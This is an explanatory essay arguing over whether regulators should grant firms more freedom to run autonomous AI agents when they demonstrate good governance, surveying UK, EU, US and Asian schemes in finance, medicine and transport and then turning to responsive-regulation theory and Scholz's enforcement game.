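# Granting AI deployers latitude in proportion to demonstrated governance

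## The proposal and the argument for it

The proposal would have regulators give a firm more freedom in using AI agents if it shows that it governs them well, and less if it doesn't. AI agents are AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. The proposal covers sectors where firms already answer to a regulator, such as banking, medicine and transport.

Suppose two banks want to use the same AI model to make the same kinds of payments. The agent would read suppliers' invoices, check them against orders and pay them without an employee approving each payment. The first bank has capped what the agent may pay and to whom, and has spent months testing it with forged invoices. It also logs every step the agent takes and has practised switching it off during a working day. The second bank has a responsible AI policy signed by its board, but has taken none of these steps.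 Should the regulator treat the two banks differently?

The second bank is a common type. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage tests and periodic reviews. A regulator that knows only that a bank has a policy therefore knows almost nothing about how it differs from the rest. Payments are also a sensitive area for a regulator to know so little about. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make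 investment decisions.

Each bank in the example is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own services, as opposed to the developer that built the model. The lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call a deployer the "user" in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Latitude means any freedom that a regulator grants one firm and withholds from another. Here it is permission to run an agent without human approval, but elsewhere it might be fewer inspections, a waived rule or a reduced penalty.

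Demonstrated governance is a firm's evidence that it identifies, controls, monitors and corrects the risks of its AI. Reed and colleagues found these four tasks in every regime they compared, from data protection to UK finance. For the payment agent, the bank has to anticipate that fraudsters will send forged invoices, set the cap, check the logs for odd payments, and change the system when a forgery gets through. It also has to keep records of all this, because it can't demonstrate its governance without them.

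The idea has a familiar model inside firms. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, describes a scheme in which a firm fully supervises each new agent skill at first and loosens the supervision as the skill builds an incident-free record, much as it would with a newly hired engineer. Much of the difficulty with the proposal comes from the fact that a regulator sees mostly what a firm shows it, whereas the firm watches its own agents at work every day.

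### Governance tiers and risk tiers

Regulators already sort AI systems, usually by how much harm a use could do. A risk tier is a class of duties set by how dangerous a use is, whoever the firm is. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the heaviest duties fall on systems in the high-risk class, whichever company runs them. A governance tier is a class of freedoms that depends on how well the regulator judges a particular firm to govern itself. A regulatory system can have either, both or neither. Suppose a regulator is writing a rule on when an employee must approve an agent's payments (the sums are invented):

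- Neither: an employee approves every payment, at both banks.
- Risk tiers only: at both banks the agent pays sums up to £100 alone, and an employee approves anything larger.
- Governance tiers only: at the bank with tested controls the agent pays any sum alone, and at the other an employee approves everything.
- Both: the agent pays up to £5,000 alone at the bank with tested controls and up to £100 alone at the other.

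A regulator has to know about uses to set risk tiers and about firms to set governance tiers. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, give a reason to think that knowing about uses will not be enough. The same language model can summarise articles and support clinical decisions on the same day. Even a use that keeps its label can change in practice. Lenders introduced credit-scoring software as "decision support", and it gradually took over the decision as human reviewers deferred to it. A risk tier for credit scoring would not reflect whether a particular lender's reviewers still use their own judgement.

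*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) bases limits on the agent rather than the firm deploying it. It proposes measuring how independently and persistently an agent pursues its goals, then setting limits for each domain under a uniform framework, with a hard ceiling that no agent may exceed. A regulator could combine these risk tiers with governance tiers, so that firms with good records get more freedom below the ceiling but still cannot exceed it.

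### Knowledge, control and the five human roles

Regulation usually assumes that the people in a regulated firm know what risks their work creates and control that work, though this is rarely written into the rules. Reed and colleagues argue that agents weaken both that knowledge and that control.

Deployers lose knowledge because the human sets the goal and the agent picks the means. Reed and colleagues call these "goal autonomy" and "solution autonomy". A bank might tell its agent to pay suppliers on time, for example. The agent decides which invoices to take first, which software tools to use and whether to recruit another AI system to help, and its behaviour may change as it accumulates interactions, so the bank cannot list its actions in advance. The bank cannot rely on the agent's account afterwards either, because a language model's explanation of its reasoning may not match how it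 reached the decision. The developer and other suppliers of the system also hold some of the information the bank would need. The bank's control weakens because the agent acts directly, with no employee between the decision and the payment.

Reed and colleagues think agents are harder for banks to predict than staff, because agents do not reason as people do. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause. If another company built it, its tolerance for risk may also be very different from the bank's, and this may be hard for the bank to detect.

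Another reply is that the regulator should ignore governance and judge results. Organisations do have little legal room to blame the machine. A scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected frauds. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator dismissed the argument. Yet Reed and colleagues find that responsibility for outcomes softens in practice. Even the best governance only reduces risk, so regulators have trouble justifying severe penalties for an isolated failure. The standard then moves towards something like due diligence, which requires the regulator to judge governance after all.

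How far knowledge and control weaken depends on what the human still does. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA's board, describes five human roles along a spectrum of autonomy. The right-hand column below gives the review's assessment of how well the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, still works for each role.

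| Human role | Division of work | Example | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | AI summarises a product's terms | Works well |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | AI compares savings products while the user refines the search | Works well |
| Consultant | AI leads or recommends; the human guides and decides | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Works well, though humans may need to challenge the AI's output |
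| Approver | AI prepares the action; the human authorises it | AI prepares a transfer for sign-off | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | AI acts within set limits; the human monitors | AI carries out actions and logs them for review | Firms will probably struggle to show meaningful human control |

"More autonomy" means moving down this table. Both banks want to turn their employees from approvers into observers. Mills expects the most strain at this step, and existing payment rules assume that a human approves. Few firms have gone that far. In the survey that DIGIT reports, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for tasks such as initiating payments or executing trades, or planned to within the next year.

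Mills took the five roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. A regulator can therefore grant or refuse a level of autonomy without changing the underlying model. What the agent has the power to do is also a separate setting. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that people have fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy rises, and proposes narrowing the agent's powers to compensate. A bank might therefore stop requiring approvals but confine the agent to a fixed list of suppliers.

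Under the proposal, how much autonomy is allowed depends on the governance a firm has already shown. This differs in its starting point from the common view that governance should grow with autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses the same five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones.

Regulators have a practical reason to find this proposal attractive. If they do not know what risks each deployment creates, they cannot write detailed safeguards for a whole sector, and Reed and colleagues conclude that they may have to rely on firms to devise their own. American bank regulators are already partly in that position. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), their April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI but affirms that each bank remains responsible for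 governing what the guidance does not cover. When firms devise their own safeguards, their skill at doing so matters a great deal. But the firms also lack knowledge of the risks, and a bank cannot manage a risk it has no way to foresee.

### The five premises

The proposal might reduce harm by sorting firms, so that agents act alone only where the controls are good. It might also spur them, because the bank with the policy document now has a reason to build what its rival has built. The argument as a whole needs five premises:

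1. Firms respond to conditional treatment.
2. Better governance means less harm.
3. A regulator can tell good governance from its appearance.
4. The regulator will withdraw latitude when it should.
5. The gains exceed the cost of mistakes.

Sorting firms by their governance could do some good even if no firm changed its behaviour. But sorting firms and spurring them to improve their governance are both pointless if governance does not reduce harm, or if the regulator cannot recognise good governance.

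The argument for the first premise is mostly financial. An agent that waits for approval saves a bank less labour than one that does not, so banks have a reason to invest in good controls if doing so earns them permission to drop the approval. Firms have adapted to such conditions before, including firms outside the regulator's direct reach. Reed and colleagues recount that when the FCA required financial firms to secure certain commitments from their IT suppliers, suppliers began to offer terms written for the financial sector. But monitoring creates a record of what a firm knew and when, which a regulator can use against it, so some firms may choose not to monitor even if that means giving up the latitude.

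The second premise seems almost obvious, given what governance consists of. Mills notes that a model that passed its tests at launch can become less reliable as fraud patterns and customers change, and a firm that has stopped monitoring the model will not notice. The bank with logs and a rehearsed shutdown can halt a bad run of payments early, while the other bank may not learn of the problem until an unpaid supplier complains. However, Reed and colleagues call the design of safeguards largely "informed guesswork" when a firm knows neither the risk nor the setting in which it will appear, and it is not obvious that careful guessing prevents much more harm than casual guessing.

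Regulators judge governance through governance signals, which are observable signs of it such as a certificate, an audit report or a named responsible manager. Some evidence is hard to fake, which supports the third premise. A supervisor can send the payment agent a forged invoice, ask for last month's logs, or order a shutdown drill and watch. Mills recommends that the FCA strengthen its expectations so that firms can show how their controls work in operation as well as before launch. But if nobody has much insight into the agent's behaviour, governance may become what Reed and colleagues call "a performative exercise", and it could be hard to distinguish a firm that only appears to be in control from one that is.

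Latitude granted as a conditional permission is easier to withdraw than a general right, because the regulator need only find that the conditions no longer hold. It may also notice problems sooner than it used to, since Mills wants the FCA to build AI tools that monitor firms more or less continuously. But the signs may be ambiguous, because one bad payment reveals little about whether the agent will repeat the mistake. By the time the signs are clear, the bank may have moved its payment staff to other work, making the latitude harder to withdraw.

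The fifth premise compares the proposal with treating every firm alike. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, that around 900,000 people have no bank account, and that £300bn sits in accounts paying little interest. Agents that manage people's money within agreed limits could help with all three problems, and a rule that requires human approval everywhere loses part of this benefit even at firms that could deliver it safely. The proposal's risk is a false pass, where the regulator judges a poorly governed firm to be well governed. The damage may also spread well beyond the firm assessed. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a Bank of England warning that autonomous systems could amplify market volatility and liquidity pressures. This could happen if many agents reacted to similar information, even if every bank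 had earned its latitude.

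## Kinds of latitude and the AI schemes that grant them

The two banks wanted only the freedom to let the payment agent act without an employee's approval. Regulators can grant other freedoms, and some already grant them to firms that build or use AI. These freedoms fall into four kinds, which differ in when a firm must produce evidence and in how much damage can result if a firm passes when it should have failed.

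### The four kinds

Lighter supervision means fewer inspections, shorter reports or less frequent questions, while all the rules stay in force. A firm usually earns it with a good record or an internal monitoring system that the regulator has reviewed. If the firm's standards slip, the regulator can easily return it to the ordinary inspection schedule. But a regulator that visits less often will take longer to notice.

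A waiver lifts or alters a particular rule for a particular firm. Under UK financial law, the FCA may waive one of its own rules if a firm shows that following it would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers. A bank might argue that a human signature on each payment adds nothing when software already checks every invoice against an order. If those checks turn out to be poor, the regulator restores the rule and the bank needs people to sign payments again.

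A reduced penalty or a legal defence helps a firm only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the bank's agent pays a forger with customers' money. The bank can use its testing records to argue for a smaller fine or no liability at all, but if the records are weak, it pays in full. This approach saves the regulator work because it has to examine only the firms that get into trouble. But the incentive is weaker than it looks, because the bank won't learn whether its controls were good enough until there is a case.

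Permission for more autonomy lets an AI system do something that a person previously had to do or approve. The firm saves labour, or can sell a service that would otherwise cost too much. It usually has to produce evidence about its management and about the system in that specific use, such as a record of supervised operation. If the firm falls short, a person has to approve the system's actions again or the service stops. Wrongly passing a firm can do more harm with this kind of latitude than with the others, because the badly governed system is already acting on the public by the time the regulator finds out.

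### Finance

Much of what financial regulators wrote about AI agents in 2026 tells firms what to demonstrate without offering them anything in return. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page from late November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu reports that a regulated firm must show it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. It must also decide whether to accept payments that a customer's agent instructs, and what it would owe if one went wrong. A firm that does all this well has met its existing duties, and the FCA promises it no extra freedom for doing so.

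Customers make part of the decision about autonomy. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction or letting the agent work within preset limits. A customer can therefore choose to be an approver or an observer, whatever the quality of the firm's governance. But the FCA has said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, as O'Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

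Whether a firm needs FCA authorisation also depends on what its agent does. An app that only presents financial information may not need it, but Business Quarter notes that the same app could become regulated if its maker adds functions. Because the requirement is based on risk, even a technology company with excellent controls needs authorisation if its agent starts arranging loans. The FCA has said it will use its powers against companies that operate without the required authorisation.

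The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its work with firms. The examples cover consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which is based on a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the FCA has long refused to write AI-specific rules, but firms were struggling to see how the existing ones applied, and a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. Supervisors can now compare a firm with the examples. Latham & Watkins expects scrutiny to increase, so it advises firms to prepare evidence.

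Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 financial companies. If they are right, ordinary enforcement will put pressure on weak firms to improve, even without a scheme that rewards strong ones.

The FCA's AI Live Testing comes closer to the proposal. In this pilot, firms try out an AI system on real customers while working with the regulator. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* require a working prototype that the firm plans to deploy within a few months. The firm must have identified the risks specific to its AI and already done some testing. It must also be able to show how it would test the system live against those risks, and show that governance principles influenced the design.

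The pilot has three phases. First, the firm and the FCA discuss the system, its oversight and what could go wrong. Then the FCA and Advai, a company that provides the FCA with technical support, assess whether the firm's planned tests and safeguards address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system in the market, monitors it and evaluates the findings with the FCA. During the pilot, the FCA may give the firm individual guidance or waive or modify a requirement. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, and a firm that materially changes its use of the AI has to discuss the change with the FCA.

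The FCA pilot offers possible latitude in exchange for demonstrated governance, but on a small scale, with two planned cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each. Besides governance, the selection panel considers how innovative the use is, how it might benefit consumers and markets, and whether the cohort has a reasonable mix of large and small firms. A bank with excellent controls could therefore lose out to one with adequate controls but a more original payment agent. Admitted firms receive no certificate, since the FCA says the pilot does not cover auditing or technical certification.

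Firms do seem to want this sort of help. When the FCA (2026) announced the second cohort, it also reported that applications to two of its older innovation services had risen by 49% in a year. This only weakly supports the first premise, that firms respond to conditional treatment, because the rise might simply reflect more firms building AI products.

Mills's fourth recommendation is to build on this work by giving the FCA's AI Lab, which includes Live Testing, the ability to assess AI models and systems itself, so that the FCA does not have to rely solely on what firms and suppliers tell it. He adds that this should not become a certification function. That would rule out the simplest kind of governance tier, in which a certificate marks a firm or system as deserving more freedom. It would also mean that the FCA does not have to vouch for systems that may change after it has tested them.

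The recommendations before and after that one are closer to risk tiers. The third would have the FCA track firms as they move along the autonomy spectrum and set expectations in proportion to autonomy and risk. The fifth would set minimum conditions for any agent that acts for a consumer, however well or badly the firm behind it is run. The agent would need valid instructions, a link to an established identity and a mandate that other parties can verify. The mandate would state what the agent may do, within what limits, and how the customer can revoke it.

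Mills would develop the standards through open finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms. He concedes that open finance may mature more slowly than firms adopt AI, so agents could spread into savings or lending before common standards exist. The decision is the FCA's, and LawFuel reports that the FCA confirmed in a speech that it is building his recommendations into its current work.

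American banks have less guidance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency jointly issued SR 26-2, which leaves out agentic AI. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* describes how agents in financial firms can outgrow the label "decision support", much as credit-scoring software did. Staff gradually relax the confirmation requirements and raise the limits until an agent can do serious damage but is still governed like a cautious pilot project. No one in particular decided to give it that power. A scheme of governance tiers would at least require someone to make that decision and record it.

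Regulators in Asia also emphasise guidance. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed a November paper from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's bank regulator, but that smaller banks could find its demands on model governance hard to meet. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a model governance framework for agentic AI in all sectors. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, to make people meaningfully accountable for it, and to test and monitor it. The framework is voluntary, and following it does not exempt an organisation from any law.

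### Medicine

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 offers a more direct exchange. It set up a state office that can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a firm. The state then treats the firm more leniently for a trial period, for example by lowering fines or giving it time to fix a breach before any penalty. The firm has to show that it has the skill and money to run the trial responsibly, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has an effective plan for monitoring those risks. The trial must be limited in scale and can last a year, with one extension of up to another year.

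In January 2026 the state announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes riskier groups such as ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The system can then renew medicines in that class by itself. Doctors check its work afterwards, and it passes doubtful cases to them.

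So the doctors first approve renewals and later only observe them, with the change made one class of medicine at a time. Counting renewals separately for each class is sensible, because a system that handles blood-pressure tablets well may still handle antidepressants badly. The pilot combines several of the ideas above. The excluded drugs are a risk tier, the agreement softens enforcement for one firm, and the system earns more autonomy through the 250 reviewed renewals.

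The evidence the company gave the state was less closely matched to the task. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plan agreed with the clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is different from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug, where the danger is often a change since the last prescription, such as a new medicine or failing kidneys. Agreement with clinicians is also an imperfect measure, because a shared mistake counts as a success.

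The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once tried something much closer to a pure governance tier. It normally reviews medical software product by product, but under its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in 2017, it would appraise the company first. A company that showed excellence in areas such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity could then expect a faster review of its software, or no review for some lower-risk products. The nine participants included Apple, Roche, Samsung and smaller firms such as Pear Therapeutics.

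The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 without adopting the scheme. According to its final report, the agency could try the approach on only a few products because it had to work within an existing route to market that suited few of them. It concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation. The pilot therefore didn't settle whether an excellent company reliably makes safe software, but it showed that a regulator may lack the legal power to treat firms differently.

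The FDA now has a narrower tool, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer usually has to go back to the FDA before selling a device with significantly changed software, which is awkward for AI that developers may want to retrain often. Congress created this alternative in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on AI devices two years later. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan still legally requires a new application.

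A firm earns this waiver by showing how it will manage change. But the FDA judges the plan for each device, not the company as a whole, so a good plan for one product earns no latitude for the next. The latitude also goes to the manufacturer, so a hospital that deploys the device gets none for monitoring it well, even though the hospital may be the first to notice that an update has made the device worse.

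### Transport

California grants autonomy to driverless cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which issues them in its own stages.

The company has to show more to test without a driver. It must keep a communication link to the car, train the people who supervise it remotely, and give the police a plan for dealing with a driverless vehicle. It must also certify that it has tested the car in conditions like those it will meet on the road. Companies that test have to report collisions to the DMV within ten days, and the DMV publishes the reports. Since July 2026, the police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer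 when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV evidence that does not depend on the company.

The DMV can also suspend the permits it grants. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. In October one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information to the regulator.

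The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes authorisation of a self-driving vehicle depend on the company as well as the vehicle. The government must find that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, under a safety standard that aims for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver. Each vehicle must also have a company that answers for how it drives, and that company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and capable of meeting its obligations. A separate licence covers operators of vehicles with no responsible person on board, which is the closest the Act comes to assessing a deployer.

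A company that falls short can face a fine, an order to fix the problem, or the loss of its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false or misleading, which addresses the sort of conduct the DMV alleged at Cruise. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the full system has no track record yet.

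### Penalties and defences

Texas takes a firm's governance into account after a violation. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A firm can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through, for instance, testing or user feedback. An internal review also counts, but only if the firm substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

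The Texas attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A violation that the firm cannot fix carries a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000. A firm that looks for its own mistakes therefore has a good chance of avoiding a large penalty, which partly answers the worry that monitoring creates evidence a regulator can use against the firm. The weak point is the phrase "substantially complies", because NIST's framework is voluntary guidance about process, and a firm could follow most of it on paper without reducing much risk. Texas also lets a firm test an AI system in a sandbox for up to 36 months with certain state rules suspended, as long as the firm reports to the state every quarter.

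Colorado went further in its AI Act of 2024, which required deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that decide on loans or jobs, to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact. A firm that followed the NIST framework or an equivalent, and that found and cured its own violation, would have had a defence. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it, before it took effect, with a narrower one due to start in January 2027. The new law relies on notices to consumers and human review of adverse decisions. It drops the risk-management duties, which removes most of the reason for giving firms credit for following a framework.

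The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), leaves more to judgement. In its Regulatory Action Policy, it tells organisations that it will consider strong accountability arrangements when deciding how to respond to a breach, along with whether they reported the problem themselves and helped to resolve it. The ICO must also by law consider an organisation's technical and organisational measures when setting a fine, which can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

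The ICO's policy applies to any organisation that handles personal data, whatever technology it uses. But an organisation cannot tell in advance how much its records will save it, and an agent that pays suppliers may handle too little personal data for the policy to matter. The Texan defence and the ICO's policy both alter what a mistake costs the firm, which could lead it to build better controls, but neither changes the agent's freedom.

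### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act works mostly through risk tiers. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also report any serious incident it finds. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already bind them, but this small concession applies to every such institution.

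The classes also leave gaps. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but does not list paying suppliers' invoices, regardless of how much money the agent can move or how little anyone supervises it. Neither bank in the earlier example would owe these duties for its payment agent.

Two other parts of the Act do depend on the firm's conduct. Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox, where a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. If the company keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith, they cannot fine it for breaching the Act there, though it remains liable for any harm to others. When it leaves, it receives a report that it can use as evidence in seeking approval for the system, and authorities must take that report into account. The sandboxes are mainly for developers, however, so a deployer that buys its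 agent from someone else has less to gain from them. Outside the sandboxes, regulators setting a fine must consider what safeguards the firm had, much as the ICO does.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Under changes that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026, they start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The deadline for national sandboxes moved from August 2026 to August 2027.

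### Governance tiers, risk tiers and results

The table covers the schemes that grant some latitude. The FCA's agentic AI page, Mills's third and fifth recommendations and the EU's deployer duties belong with the risk tiers because they set expectations according to what the AI does. The FCA's good-practice report and Singapore's framework describe good governance but grant no latitude for it, and SR 26-2 sets no tier for agents.

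| Scheme | Latitude | Type of tier | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA AI Live Testing | Guidance, possible waivers | Mixture | Examples of practice; evaluation due towards the end of 2026 |
| Utah agreements and prescription pilot | Softer enforcement, more autonomy | Mixture | Company's own comparison with clinicians, from before the launch |
| FDA Pre-Cert (ended 2022) | Lighter review | Governance tier, with some weight on product risk | Final report |
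| FDA change control plans | Waiver of repeat applications | Mixture, judged device by device | Authorisations of individual devices |
| California driverless permits | More autonomy | Mixture | Collision reports |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | More autonomy | Mixture | Full system not yet in force |
| Texas defence | No liability | Governance tier | Too new for a record of cases |
| Colorado defence of 2024 | No liability | Mixture | Replaced before it took effect |
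| ICO policy | Reduced penalty | Governance tier | Individual enforcement decisions |
| EU sandboxes | No fines for breaches in the sandbox | Mixture | National deadline is August 2027 |

The schemes that come closest to sorting deployers by governance alone mostly affect penalties. When regulators let a machine act without a human, as in Utah and California, they also restrict its use and ask for evidence about the machine itself.

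The published results answer few of the questions about the five premises. California's collision reports allow outsiders to follow how the cars perform, but they cannot show whether companies drove more safely because the next permit depended on it. That would require a comparison with similar companies that faced no such condition. The FDA's report on Pre-Cert is the fullest account of a scheme that graded firms, but the agency had too few products to find out whether the grades predicted anything. The FCA's evaluation will cover perhaps twenty firms, all volunteers that the regulator chose partly because they were ready.

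## The enforcement pyramid

Regulators were debating the first premise, that firms respond to conditional treatment, long before anyone deployed an AI agent. One camp believed that companies obey the law only when they face tough sanctions, and the other believed that gentle persuasion works. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that each camp was right about some firms some of the time. Under their theory, also called responsive regulation, a regulator should start with persuasion and then match its treatment of a firm to the firm's conduct.

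John Braithwaite, a criminologist, spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes. He found that managers often agreed to costly improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, because the law required it or because the inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit. A regulator that treats such people as crooks insults them, and they start looking for loopholes. Punishment also takes up inspectors' time, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes every violation will spend more time in court than in mines. But some managers care mainly about money, and they will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades.

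### The two pyramids

The enforcement pyramid is a series of increasingly severe responses to a single firm, with persuasion at the wide base and loss of licence at the tip. Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home ties confused residents to their chairs because this needs fewer staff. The inspector first talks to the manager about other ways to prevent falls. If nothing changes, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine. The next steps are criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. If the home reforms at any stage, the regulator forgives it and goes back to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite offered this series as one example, and thought that banking would need different steps.

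The second pyramid applies to a whole industry, and its steps are ways of regulating. For banks that use payment agents, they might look like this:

1. Self-regulation: the banks agree among themselves when an agent may pay without approval.
2. Enforced self-regulation: each bank writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them and punishes breaches. This is close to meta-regulation, in which the regulator requires and inspects a firm's own system for managing risk.
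3. Command regulation with discretionary punishment: the regulator writes the rules and decides case by case whether to punish.
4. Command regulation with fixed punishment: every breach brings a penalty, and the regulator has no power to let anyone off.

Ayres and Braithwaite compare the last step to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show it will not retreat. Each step up makes the rules harder to evade but less flexible. The banks therefore have a reason to make the gentler arrangement work, and their trade association has a reason to discipline any member whose conduct might end it for the others.

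### Why a severe tip is supposed to help

A regulator that relies mainly on persuasion still needs the power to close a business, because a firm that faces only persuasion can save money by negotiating for as long as possible. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty, delay no longer saves money, so most firms should settle early and the regulator should rarely need the heavier penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that regulators can rely more on persuasion when they have more severe penalties available.

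The middle of the pyramid matters as much as the tip. A regulator whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would not accept this for an ordinary offence, and the station knows that. The same would be true if a regulator could punish a large bank only by shutting it down. Small penalties work no better when the regulator has nothing harsher to escalate to. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the US workplace safety regulator for constantly issuing tiny fines, which annoyed firms without frightening them.

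They also want the regulator to keep the threat in the background. Psychologists have found that people are less likely to adopt a rule as their own when they think they are obeying it for a reward or to avoid punishment. A bank whose supervisor opens every meeting by mentioning fines may learn only to satisfy the supervisor.

In 1992 there was little evidence that having a severe sanction at the tip of the pyramid improves results. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, on which Braithwaite had worked, found that some, including the central bank, had enormous powers they hardly ever used, but the data could not show whether these regulators got better results. Braithwaite later accepted in *Limits on violence; limits on responsive regulatory theory* (2014) that the claim does not hold for social conflict in general. Nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed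 struggle, and a violent wing makes a disciplined nonviolent movement less effective. A protest movement is very different from a bank regulator, but the finding undermines the idea that holding a severe option in reserve always helps.

### The enforcement game

The mathematical argument comes from Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which treats regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Scholz's example is a factory that has to cut its air pollution. He based the two outcomes in which both players cooperate or both act selfishly on real cases in California, and invented the other two.

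| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2m; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4m; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1m; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3m; pollution falls by 75 tons |

The $4 million is the firm's cost when it develops a cleaner process in good faith and the regulator then insists on the standard equipment as well. If the two meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whether the regulator is flexible or strict. The regulator gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So they end up in the bottom right-hand cell, although both would prefer the top left.

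Repeated meetings change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means being flexible in the first round and then responding to whatever the firm did in the round before. Let *w* be the weight that the firm gives today to a dollar in the next round, somewhere between 0 and 1. A firm that always evades saves $1 million in the first round, then pays $3 million instead of $2 million in every later one. In today's terms, those extra costs in millions are:

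*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w* / (1 − *w*)

When *w* is greater than 0.5, this is more than the $1 million saved by evading, so the firm does better to comply. Alternating between evasion and compliance doesn't help either, because the firm saves $1 million in one round and pays an extra $2 million in the next. A firm that is already evading also does better to stop. It pays $4 million instead of $3 million for one round, but then saves $1 million in every later round.

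The general condition depends on the firm's four payoffs: *t* from evading a flexible regulator, *r* from complying with a flexible one, *p* from evading a strict one and *s* from complying with a strict one. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when *w* exceeds both (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*). In the example, both fractions equal 0.5.

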